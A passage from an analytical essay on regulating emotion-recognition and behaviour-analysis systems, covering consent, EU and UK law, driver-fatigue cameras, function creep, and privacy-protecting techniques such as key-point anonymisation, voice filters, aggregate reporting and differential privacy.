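- The stickers referred people to the company's website or the guest services desk for the privacy policy. At the Toronto Eaton Centre, an employee at the desk seemed confused when investigators asked for it. On a second visit the employee printed a shorter privacy statement instead.
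- The relevant sentence came about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word policy. It said that cameras "may assist us in predicting demographic information", which would not lead anyone to expect facial analysis at a map.
- The cameras sat behind protective glass at the edge of the screen, where few people would notice them.

The commissioners concluded that the company needed express opt-in consent before it captured an image, because shoppers would not reasonably expect a map to analyse their faces and because facial biometrics are sensitive. They suggested showing a message on the screen as soon as the camera detected a face, with an option to refuse and still use the map. This would give shoppers a real choice, but the camera would have to scan for faces before anyone had answered. Since the maps were touchscreens, the company could have kept the camera off and asked for consent when someone first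 touched the screen.

Cadillac Fairview disputed the findings and paid no fine. It removed the software and deleted the data, but it refused to promise to seek opt-in consent if it used such software again.

### Whether people read notices

The EDPB wants warning signs at eye level, where people see them before they enter the monitored area. A sign should give the purpose of the monitoring, the name of the organisation, people's rights and where to find more details. This is sensible, but it assumes that people read signs and look up the details.

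The best-known research concerns websites. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 participants to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. Under the terms of service, users agreed to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the participants missed this.

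Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that reading the policy of every website an average American visits would take more than 200 hours a year. Few people have that much time, so it would be wrong to call those who don't read the policies careless. A person crossing a city also passes many cameras without choosing to.

How a company asks for consent also affects whether people give it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested cookie banners and found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, though people's views about cookies had presumably not changed. A company that reports a 90% acceptance rate for emotion analysis should also show the screen on which people accepted it.

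Website studies can't show how many people notice a sign in a station. A sign is easier to read than a policy because it is shorter, but people see it while walking, often in a crowd. The investigators' trip to the guest services desk is only an anecdote, but it is telling because they knew exactly what to ask for and still had trouble getting it.

### Ways to make refusal possible

One proposal is to analyse people only in places they have chosen to enter. A museum could put an emotion-sensing exhibit in a side room with a notice at the door, and a metro operator could put its survey panel in a booth. The main route must stay free of analysis. If the unmonitored entrance is at the far end of the building or has a much longer queue, refusing is inconvenient, and the GDPR's test of detriment is a good way to judge whether the inconvenience is too great.

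Employers can also ask for consent again. An employee who agreed in their first week may no longer want the same thing two years later, after a new manager has arrived and the software has gained new functions. But people who see the same box before every meeting, five times a day, will soon click it without reading. It would be more reasonable to ask again when something changes, such as the purpose or the people who receive the results, and to keep an off switch visible the rest of the time.

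A third approach is to let people refuse automatically through their devices. Most websites ignored an early browser signal called Do Not Track because nothing obliged them to obey it. A later one, Global Privacy Control, has worked better in California, where businesses must treat it as a request not to sell or share personal data. A phone or badge could broadcast a similar refusal to cameras and microphones.

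In 2007, researchers at Berkeley built *Respectful Cameras*, a system that let people opt out of having their faces shown on video. People who wanted privacy wore a coloured hat or vest, and the software covered their faces. The camera still had to examine everyone to find the hats and vests, and the people who valued privacy most became the easiest to pick out. A phone signal is less visible, but the system still has to examine people to work out which face belongs to which phone. Both methods rely on people who object to act, and treat anyone without the right clothing or phone as willing.

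When the EDPB's draft guidelines on cameras mentioned that people could object in advance, the German digital association Bitkom (2019) asked how anyone was supposed to implement this. The simplest answer is to leave the analysis off until somebody turns it on for themselves. That works for a booth or a personal app, but it rules out analysing a crowd.

### A meeting of ten

Ten colleagues join a video call. Their company, in a country that doesn't ban emotion inference at work, offers software that scores each participant's engagement and stress and sends a summary to the team leader. Nine accept and one, Ines, declines.

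Leaving her name out of the summary is not enough. To respect her refusal, the system has to do several things:

1. It asks everyone privately before the analysis begins, and treats no answer as a no.
2. It separates Ines's video and sound from the rest before it measures anything. Computing her score and then hiding it would still be analysis.
3. It leaves her words out of any emotion labels based on the transcript.
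4. It stops scoring the others' reactions while she speaks. Otherwise the summary could say that stress rose during her presentation, which is information about Ines.
5. It lets any of the other nine withdraw halfway through, and deletes the scores they no longer want it to keep.

If Ines is the only one of ten people in a meeting who refuses to be analysed, excluding her is feasible on a video call because each person has a separate stream. It is much harder in a meeting room with a single camera, because the software has to identify which face to ignore. Recognising Ines would require a biometric template of the one person who refused. The software could instead store templates of the other nine and ignore anyone who didn't match, but it would still have to measure Ines's face to check for a match.

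The EDPB discusses almost the same problem in a hotel that wants to use facial recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the EDPB says the hotel must either get consent from every guest the camera scans or set up the system so that it doesn't capture biometric data from guests who haven't consented. For the meeting room, this means giving the nine their own cameras and microphones, finding Ines a good seat outside the frame, or switching the analysis off.

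Even a perfectly executed refusal gives something away. The team leader receives nine scores and can see who is missing. Suppose the leader assumes that one employee in ten is unhappy, that half of unhappy employees would refuse, and that only 5% of the others would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ines is unhappy, given that she refused, is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

It was 10% before she refused. The leader has drawn a conclusion about Ines's feelings without any analysis of her face or voice. That conclusion may well be wrong, because she may object on principle or have a medical condition she doesn't want to discuss. The other nine can probably work this out, and some of them may have accepted for that reason.

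The company could hide refusals by having the software also leave out each willing participant with a probability of 20%. The same calculation would then give about 22% instead of 53%. But if the software chose at random again for every meeting, a willing participant would be missing from five meetings in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so after a few weeks the leader would know that Ines had refused. To prevent this, the software would have to leave out the same willing participants each time, and they would never get the feedback they had agreed to.

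A unanimity rule protects Ines better. Everyone votes secretly, and the analysis runs only if all ten accept. The leader learns that somebody refused but not who. If each person has a 90% chance of accepting, the analysis will run in about 35% of meetings. When one person refuses, the nine who wanted feedback lose it, and they may start asking who refused.

The company could avoid most of this by sending each score only to the person it describes. The team leader would then get no report for Ines to be missing from.

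## The case for permitted purposes under supervision

Supporters of a purpose-based approach argue that neither a ban nor a consent rule suits every use of emotion and behaviour analysis, because the consequences of refusing vary. If an employee declines to be analysed in a meeting, colleagues lose at most some feedback, whereas a bus driver who declines a drowsiness camera puts everyone on board at risk. Supporters would permit uses that protect life or health, and have someone other than the deployer check that the system stays within its limits.

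Employees can seldom refuse freely, so a rule that relied only on consent would exclude driver-fatigue cameras even if every driver wanted them. Somebody who has collapsed on a station platform can't consent at all. EPIC's proposed ban has no exception for medical or safety uses, so it could rule out systems that would help either of them. The case for permitting specific purposes needs only some uses that work well enough for a purpose most people accept, even if emotion inference doesn't work well in general. Detecting driver fatigue is probably the best candidate.

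### Driver fatigue

Most fatigue cameras track the eyelids. The software measures how far the eyes are open and calculates the share of the past minute or so in which they were at least 80% closed, which researchers call PERCLOS. A driver whose eyes are that far closed for nine seconds of a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. Ordinary blinks are too short to add much. Some vehicles have no fatigue camera and infer drowsiness from steering instead.

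Researchers can check this measure against tired people's performance. David Dinges and Richard Grace reported in *PERCLOS* (1998) that the measure tracked sleep-deprived volunteers' lapses on a reaction-time test more closely than blink detectors or brainwave measures did.

Drowsiness also causes more crashes than police records suggest, since a driver who has just crashed is usually wide awake by the time an officer arrives. Justin Owens and colleagues examined video of drivers' faces in the minutes before 701 American crashes for *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (2018). They found drowsiness in about 9% of the crashes, compared with 1–2% in official estimates.

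The evidence that cameras help is reasonably good, though it concerns drowsiness more than crashes. In *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback* (2017), Michael Fitzharris and colleagues analysed data from an Australian truck fleet. The cameras first recorded fatigue without warning anyone. When they began to warn drivers with a sound and a vibration, fatigue events fell by 66%. When the company also heard about each event as it happened and contacted the driver, the reduction from the original level reached 95%. The study compared successive periods and had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. One of the researchers worked for a company that makes such cameras.

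This result weighs against withholding all the data from the employer, because part of the benefit came from telling the company. But a dispatcher who hears that a driver is nodding off can order a rest without keeping a monthly fatigue score.

The EU's vehicle safety regulation has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. These built-in systems must delete the data immediately after processing and can't make it available to third parties. The regulation governs new vehicles, so a camera that an employer adds later may send footage to the office, subject to data protection and employment law.

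The AI Act classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, which is sensible because a sleepy driver reacts slowly whatever their mood. FPF sees little practical separation between emotions and physical states, since pain and fatigue produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions. A lowered brow might come from anger, a headache or low sun.

Under this classification, a system that only detects fatigue is also exempt from the Act's duties for emotion recognition systems, including the duty to tell people about them. It could still count as high-risk under a separate category if an employer used it to evaluate drivers' performance or behaviour.

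### Patients and people in distress

Clinical uses have some experimental support. In *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Catalin Voss and colleagues (2019) gave children with autism smart glasses that labelled family members' expressions. The children practised with them at home for six weeks. Among the 71 children in the trial, aged 6 to 12, those with the glasses improved by about 4.6 points more on a standard scale of social skills than those who continued with their usual therapy. The two groups did not clearly differ on the other three main measures, and the social skills scores came from parents, who knew which children had the glasses.

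The trial involved a few families who had agreed to take part, and the labels were for the child's benefit. A hospital that ran the same software on everyone in its waiting room would have a much weaker medical purpose, even though the setting is medical.

The best-known study on spotting people in distress at stations used human observers. In *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk of attempting suicide?* (2016), Brian Mishara and colleagues mixed 63 five-minute recordings from before suicide attempts in the Montreal metro with 56 ordinary recordings from the same cameras. Students with ten minutes' training noted what they saw. Two behaviours, leaving an object on the platform and pacing back and forth from the safety line, identified 24% of the people at risk with no false alarms.

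Fifty-six recordings are too few to show that false alarms would be rare. The true rate could still be about 5%. A camera that runs for 20 hours a day covers 240 five-minute periods, so at that rate it would raise about a dozen false alarms a day. The study also didn't test whether software could recognise the behaviours.

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on who responds, so a permission should specify the response as well as the software. A dozen false alarms might be acceptable if each one sent a member of staff to ask whether somebody was all right, but they would be much harder to justify if each one brought two police officers.

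Better detection doesn't guarantee better help, either. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021 on software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93% of cases when they received its alerts and 91% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The software relied on what callers said rather than inferring emotion, but a distress detector would also need a trial of what happens after the alert.

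### How supervision works

A good purpose is only the start. Regulators and courts in Europe use some version of a necessity and proportionality test, which comes down to these questions:

1. What harm should the system prevent? "Safety" is too vague to test, but "drivers falling asleep on night routes" is specific enough.
2. Does evidence show that it reduces this harm?
3. Could a less intrusive method do the same job?
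4. Is the benefit large enough to justify the intrusion on everyone the system analyses, including people it flags by mistake?

A system must meet every condition for permitted use. For safety uses at work, the European Commission wants an objective assessment that doesn't rest on the employer's "needs". It also expects limits on how long the system runs, whom it covers and how widely the employer uses it, and suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand. Employers must consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it.

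Britain's data protection regulator has already applied the third question. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Recording attendance was a legitimate purpose, but the company hadn't shown why it couldn't use ID cards or fobs instead.

Under the GDPR, an impact assessment must be completed in writing before the system starts. It must describe the processing, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the safeguards against them. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to respond and can forbid the processing.

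The deployer writes its own assessment and usually doesn't have to publish it, which is an obvious weakness, but courts can still examine it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found fault with South Wales Police's assessment of live facial recognition because the force had assumed that scanning passers-by didn't infringe their right to privacy. A deployer that starts from that assumption can't weigh the intrusion properly.

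Purpose limits should name the permitted outputs and recipients, because a purpose as broad as "improving operations" would permit almost anything. A fatigue camera, for example, might produce only "drowsy" or "not drowsy" and send the result only to the driver and the dispatcher on duty.

A retention limit could require a fatigue camera to overwrite its video every few minutes, but if the camera keeps an alert, it should also keep the clip that caused it. Otherwise the driver, like the phone-shop clerk, could have a bad mark that outlasts the footage. Deleting the alert and the clip together would be a fair default.

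Human review means somebody looks at the clip, can reject the alert and has time to do both. The deployer should count how often reviewers disagree with the software. If they almost never do, either the software is excellent or nobody is really checking. Sending a sample of alerts to a second reviewer without the software's label would help show which.

### The EU's high-risk duties and their delay

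Emotion recognition systems that fall outside the EU ban count as high-risk, so many of these safeguards are legal duties. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document the design, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. It must also assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database.

The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A bus operator would probably have to do this assessment, but an ordinary shop wouldn't.

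The Act's duties are weaker for systems that label emotions than for systems that identify people. When a system identifies somebody at a distance, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for a system that labels somebody "aggressive", although a guard may act on that label just as quickly.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a stadium that uses software to detect angry faces must tell spectators about the system and comply with data protection law, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements on testing and oversight.

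The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities get a later deadline instead of a permanent exemption. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027, and it weakens the argument that supervision makes a wider ban unnecessary.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion inference at work. In October 2022 the ICO warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis but did not prohibit it. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had yet to see one that met data protection requirements.

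The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (December 2025) mostly concerned facial recognition, but it also asked whether the new law should cover "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer information such as emotions or actions.

The Home Office gave three examples of what inferential technology might look for: a person being untruthful in a polygraph test, a person who has collapsed or is injured, and a person pacing at a known suicide hotspot. A bystander can see whether someone has collapsed but cannot tell by looking whether someone is lying. Pacing is also visible, but suicidal intent has to be inferred from it. A single law could cover all three, but it would need a much stricter standard of evidence for the lie detector than for the fall detector.

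The consultation proposed judging the intrusion partly by how serious the harm is, whether people give their data voluntarily and whether the police operate openly. It did not cover covert surveillance, which has its own legislation.

Several responses supported a broad scope. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to depend on a tool's purpose and function, and to cover tools that infer information about individuals or groups. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Asress Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, proposed that an Act of Parliament set general rules and the main safeguards, and that secondary legislation set detailed rules for specific technologies. Gikay argued that this would keep the law adaptable.

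The regulator now sounds more open to police use of biometrics. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible use of facial recognition and other biometric technologies, provided it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, and wants data protection law to remain central. This support is not an endorsement of emotion inference. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch called the consultation especially urgent because facial recognition had spread without specific legislation and the adoption of inferential technology was increasing.

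The government published its answer on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" and a new independent oversight body. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using a technology, according to the accompanying Home Office press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government also plans separate codes of practice for police and for businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

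Neither the press release nor the introduction to the government's response mentions emotions, so it is arguable whether "similar technologies" includes emotion inference. The plan also covers certain safeguarding work and requires systems to be based on sound science, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The safeguarding provision would suit the suicide-hotspot camera. The science requirement could exclude a great deal of emotion inference, depending on who decides what counts as sound.

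William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be, who would judge whether each application works and is acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough resources. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the framework.

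The bill's rules will apply to England and Wales. In Scotland, Webster warned, the police would decide for themselves which uses of live facial recognition are necessary and proportionate (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*). A necessity test gives much less protection when the organisation that wants the system also decides whether the test is met.

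### A bus company asks for "driver mood"

Suppose a bus company in the EU already has fatigue cameras, and the supplier offers a software update that adds "driver mood". The update needs no new hardware, and the company says calmer drivers will have fewer crashes.

Crash research gives the company's argument some support. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, Thomas Dingus and colleagues (2016) studied 905 crashes and found that visible anger, sadness, crying or agitation raised the odds of a crash nearly tenfold, while drowsiness raised them about 3.4 times. The European Commission's allowance for staff who work with dangerous machines might also cover drivers of buses full of passengers.

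The company may therefore have a safety purpose, provided it doesn't use the scores to reduce complaints about grumpy drivers. "Mood" is too broad for a safety purpose, because a sad driver isn't necessarily agitated. FPF points out that the guidelines don't distinguish mood from emotion, but the Commission reads the ban broadly, so calling the feature "mood" probably wouldn't put it outside the ban.

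The evidence of benefit is much weaker. In the crash study, people watching video saw strong emotion in only about 0.22% of ordinary driving. If *p* is that share and *r* is the factor by which emotion multiplies crash risk, the share of crashes linked to emotion is roughly *p*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)), or about 2%. Even perfect software could prevent at most about 2% of crashes, and only if every alert calmed the driver. The study also covered car drivers, who don't have passengers to deal with.

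The rarity of agitation also means that most alerts could be false. If the software caught 80% of agitated moments and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, then in 10,000 moments of driving it would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 499. Only one alert in 29 would be right, and the false ones may well agitate drivers. With the same error rates, about one drowsiness alert in five would be right, because the study found drowsiness in 1.57% of ordinary driving.

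The company could also use less intrusive methods. It can detect harsh braking and speeding without monitoring drivers' faces, give drivers a break after an abusive passenger, and let them ask for relief by radio without penalty. By comparison, the update would score drivers' feelings throughout every shift for a small and unproven gain.

The company should keep the fatigue camera and refuse the update that adds mood alerts. EPIC suggests limits on driving hours and sensors that detect swerving, which are a serious alternative to the camera. To justify the update, the company would need to show that mood alerts reduce crashes more than these methods do, and the fatigue camera would have to pass the same test. But tired drivers can fall asleep within legal hours, and a sensor may detect a swerve too late to prevent a crash, so a company with night routes could reasonably want the camera as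 well as both of EPIC's measures.

### Function creep

Critics object that the refusal won't last, because once the camera is on the dashboard, a new manager can accept the update or find another use for the old recordings. Such function creep has happened often enough to take seriously.

Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid-19 contacts. But existing police powers overrode that promise, and in January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

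Sometimes lawmakers change the purpose openly. The EU set up Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to handle asylum claims, and in 2015 opened it to police searches for terrorism and serious crime. The French experiment with video analysis has likewise spread beyond the large events that first justified it.

A system's consequences can also grow while its official purpose stays the same. Amazon introduced cameras in delivery vans for safety. In *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (Motherboard, 2021), drivers said that the alerts affected their scores and bonuses, and that the cameras had penalised them when other cars cut them off.

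None of these cases involved an emotion score, but emotion scores are no harder to reuse. Supporters of permitted purposes answer that staff passes and phone records can also be misused, and that the remedy is to make reuse difficult. The Commission's ban on reusing data collected under the safety exception already prohibits using it in performance reviews. A law could go further by barring such data from disciplinary hearings, requiring a new assessment for every new function, and ending each permission on a fixed date unless the deployer shows results.

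Technical barriers are harder to reverse. Police in Aberdeen want to test BriefCam, the software that Kortrijk uses, to search recorded footage for objects. O'Sullivan reports that the software can also recognise faces and that only the terms of the proposal exclude that use. A version without face recognition would offer more protection, because officers would have to obtain new software instead of changing a policy. For the bus, the equivalent is a camera that can output only a drowsiness alert and keeps no video beyond the clip under review. A later manager could still replace the camera, but couldn't score drivers' moods from the previous year because the footage would no longer exist.

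## The case for protections built into the system

Many privacy engineers would rely on technical barriers like the bus camera's wherever they can, because an organisation can't misuse or lose data it never had. Laws, consent forms and purpose limits govern what an organisation may do with the data it holds, but it can break those rules, persuade someone to change them, or lose the data to a hacker.

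Contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how a system's design can protect data better than a promise. Data from Singapore's TraceTogether app could show who had met whom, so the police could obtain that information despite the government's promise that it would be used only for contact tracing. In the system that Apple and Google released in 2020, phones exchanged random codes and checked for matches themselves, so health authorities never held a list of encounters that a later government could decide to give the police.

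Built-in protections also reach people whom the other approaches miss. A station can't get consent from every passer-by, and a regulator can't inspect every camera every day. A camera that can output only "somebody has fallen" protects everyone in view equally, including children and people who never saw a sign about the camera. Unlike a ban, this design still allows the station to detect falls. The GDPR already requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, though it mostly lets them choose how.

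### Processing on the device

The simplest method is to analyse the recording on the device that captures it and then delete it. A fatigue camera can hold a few seconds of video in memory, sound an alarm if the driver looks drowsy, and then overwrite the video. The supplier never receives the video, so nobody can steal it from the supplier's servers.

How much on-device processing protects the driver depends on what leaves the device. If only the driver hears the alarm, the employer learns nothing. If the device deletes the video but sends "stressed, 81" to a supervisor, it protects the driver's image but still discloses the inference. The EU ban on inferring emotions at work makes no exception for software that runs on the device.

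The company that makes the device has more power over the data than anyone who receives its output. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from virtual- and augmented-reality headsets. They note that the maker has access to the raw movements before any software can protect them, and may control whether the protection is switched on. They add that the maker is usually an identifiable company with a reputation and legal duties, which gives it some reason to handle the data responsibly. But an employer who buys a camera with local processing still has to trust the manufacturer, and a software update could change what the camera sends.

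### Body key points instead of video

Systems that need to send more detail than an alarm can replace each person in the video with a stick figure made of key points such as shoulders, elbows and knees. One widely used research dataset records 25 joints with three coordinates each, or 75 numbers per frame, compared with about two million pixels in a high-definition video frame. The stick figure doesn't show the person's face, skin colour, clothes or headscarf, or what was on their desk.

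Discarding people's appearance and keeping only their posture and gestures works well for detecting falls, but it protects much less against emotion inference. The data still show slumped shoulders, crossed arms or a limp. Ibragimov and colleagues note that software trained to recognise people from their movements can often be retrained to infer something else just by changing the labels.

Reducing a person to a stick figure doesn't make them anonymous either. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Their software identified players from the movements of the head and two hands, along with data on the blocks and other objects the players were reacting to. It did not use the device details and settings that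 were also in the recordings. After training on five minutes of movement per person, it picked the right player out of the whole group 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of play, and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds. The researchers tested it on different playing sessions from those it had trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing details specific to the training sessions.

The largest earlier study had 511 participants. Nair and colleagues say that fixed attributes such as height can be enough to tell people apart in a group of that size, whereas in a group of 55,541 the software has to use how they move. In a 40-person office, fixed attributes may therefore be enough, which would make workers easier to identify.

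The result doesn't mean that a street camera can identify one passer-by among 50,000. The players were all reacting to the same kinds of prompts, the headsets measured their movements precisely, and everyone in the test was already in the database. A street camera has none of these advantages. An employer has some of them, since it can film the same people doing the same tasks every day and has a list of their names.

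Later work has tried to remove identifying information from the stick figure. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shifts each joint by about 21 centimetres on average as the person moves. During training, one set of networks tries to recognise the person from the altered movement and another tries to recognise the action. The software learns to make the first task harder and the second easier.

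They tested it on 40 people, so a random guess would be right 2.5% of the time. Identification software trained on ordinary movement data was right about 10% of the time on the altered data, which sounds like a success. But an attacker who has a copy of the anonymising software can run labelled recordings through it and train on the results. Against that attacker, the figures look like this:

| What the attacker and the user receive | People identified | Actions recognised |
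|---|---|---|
| Unaltered key points | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| An earlier method that alters each frame separately | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| The movement transferred to another person's body | 12.2% | 55.4% |

The strongest attacker in the study identified 49.3% of the MIRAGE clips. Carr and colleagues write that their method reduces identity leakage but "does not anonymize". Transferring the movement to another body hides people much better, but it makes the data much less useful and needs the complete clip, so it can't run live. The dataset's cameras filmed the same performances from several angles, which probably made identification easier than it would be with footage from another day.

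Averages also don't show who is most at risk. Attackers that had not retrained almost never identified the typical participant, but one of them recognised the most exposed participant in 43.9% of clips. The same two people tended to be the most exposed. A system that protects most employees could therefore do very little for a colleague with an unusual walk.

Many published defences have not been tested against attackers who know the data has been altered, and who are harder to stop. Of the 50 papers on defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested only attackers who didn't know this.

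### Filters for voices and faces

A filter can also hide a speaker's emotion instead of their identity. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotionless*, put a layer of software between a voice assistant and the cloud. It picks out the sensitive features of the voice, transforms them and generates a new voice that speaks the same words. This reduced identification of the speaker's emotional state by about 96%. A related system in *Emotion Filtering at the Edge* (2019) cut the accuracy of emotion recognition by about 91%, while only slightly reducing recognition of the words and the speaker.

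These are large reductions, and a call centre could use such a filter to transcribe calls without giving the transcription company its agents' tone of voice. But the filter leaves the words intact, and a sentence like "I've been crying all morning" reveals emotion without any analysis of pitch. An attacker who retrained on filtered voices might also recover part of what the filter removed, as happened with movement.

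Much of the research instead aims to preserve emotion in speech. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition to build systems that conceal who is speaking while preserving the words and the emotional state. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), the 2026 competition still counts emotion as useful information to keep. Its organisers run emotion-recognition software on the altered speech, and a higher recognition score counts in favour of the system that altered it.

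There are good reasons to keep the emotion in anonymised speech, since an emotionless voice would be useless for dubbing or for research on distress calls. But a supplier could then truthfully call a recording "anonymised" when its engineers had worked hard to preserve the emotion in it. The clerk in the phone shop needs the emotion hidden more than the identity, because the clerk's name is already on the rota. Work on movement data has a similar imbalance, with 42 of the 50 defence papers covering protection against recognition and only one covering protection of emotional or cognitive states.

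Identity and emotion are also hard to separate. Voice anonymisers typically represent the speaker as a list of numbers, and *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025) reports that this list also contains information about emotion. Many anonymisers therefore lose emotion by accident, but this is poor protection because developers regard the loss as a fault and are trying to fix it.

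Hiding part of a face may only defeat software designed to analyze whole faces. In the virtual-reality experiment by Nierula and colleagues, the headset covered the eyes and brows, and a standard face-analysis program did little better than chance, with about 16% accuracy across seven categories. A model trained for the visible lower face scored 41% on a measure that averages performance across the categories, and adding the muscle sensors raised this to 51%. The final test involved only two people, so the exact figures mean little, but a company that blurred employees' eyes would similarly be relying on the software not being trained for partly hidden faces. It would also have to consider what employees' voices reveal if a microphone is recording.

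### A team of eight

A company can release only group results instead of altering each person's data. Vendors including Myndoor offer employers aggregate reports. A common safeguard is a minimum group size, such as five people, which stops a manager from requesting the average of a one-person "team".

Reporting only team averages doesn't stop someone from working out an individual's score by subtraction. Suppose a team of eight has an average stress score of 5.0 out of 10. In the next report, one member is absent, everyone else's score is unchanged, and the average is 4.6. The scores added up to 40 (8 × 5.0) in the first report and 32.2 (7 × 4.6) in the second, so the absent employee's score was 7.8.

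Both reports meet the minimum of five. The manager needs to know only the two averages and who was on holiday. Even if the reports rounded their averages to one decimal place, the manager could work out that the employee's score is between about 7.1 and 8.5, far above everyone else's average.

In practice the other seven scores would change a little from week to week, which would make the result less exact. A manager who can see the average for a department and the average for everyone in it except the night porter can do the same calculation on a single day, without waiting for an absence. A minimum group size also fails when everybody has the same score, because a team average of 10 out of 10 reveals all eight results.

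The company could round averages to whole numbers. Here both reports would show 5, and the manager would learn nothing about the absent employee. But rounding would also hide quite large changes in the team, and it would make a move from 5.4 to 5.6 look like a full point. A better rule is to refuse any report whose group differs from that of an earlier report by fewer than five people. To enforce this rule, the software has to keep a record of every report it has issued, including those for groups that managers define themselves.

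### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with the subtraction problem more generally. It limits how much one person's data can affect what a system releases, whatever else the recipient knows. A method meets the definition with privacy parameter ε (epsilon) if changing one person's data never makes any possible output more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, but at ε = 0 the output would be useless because it would not depend on anybody's data.

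Suppose each employee's device labels its owner "stressed" or "not stressed". It then reports that label with probability 3/4 and the opposite label with probability 1/4. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this technique in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects.

A stressed employee's device reports "stressed" with probability 3/4, and an unstressed employee's device does so with probability 1/4. A "stressed" report is therefore three times as likely from a stressed employee as from an unstressed one, and a "not stressed" report is three times as likely from an unstressed employee. So e^ε = 3, and the privacy parameter ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

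One report can at most triple the odds. If a manager thought there was a 10% chance that an employee was stressed, a "stressed" report should raise that to 25%. The employee can truthfully say that the device may have reversed the answer.

The company can still estimate how many people are stressed. If *p* is the true share, the expected share of "stressed" reports is *q* = ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*q* − ½. If 320 of 800 devices report "stressed", then *q* is 40% and the estimate for *p* is 30%.

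The random reversals make this estimate uncertain. Whatever an employee's true label, the variance of a single report is ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, so the standard error of *q* for *n* employees is √(3/(16*n*)). Because the formula for *p* doubles *q*, the standard error of the estimate is twice that, or about 0.87/√*n*. This is about 3 percentage points for 800 people, which is good enough for most purposes, but about 31 points for eight people, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. If none of the eight devices reported "stressed", the estimate would be minus 50%.

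A small team can get a somewhat more accurate estimate if its members trust a person or company to hold their true labels. The holder counts the stressed employees and adds noise once, to the total. With the same ε, the standard method adds a typical error of about 1.3 people, which is 16 percentage points for the team of eight and less than a fifth of a point for 800. However, the holder then has a list of who is stressed, which adding noise on each device was meant to prevent.

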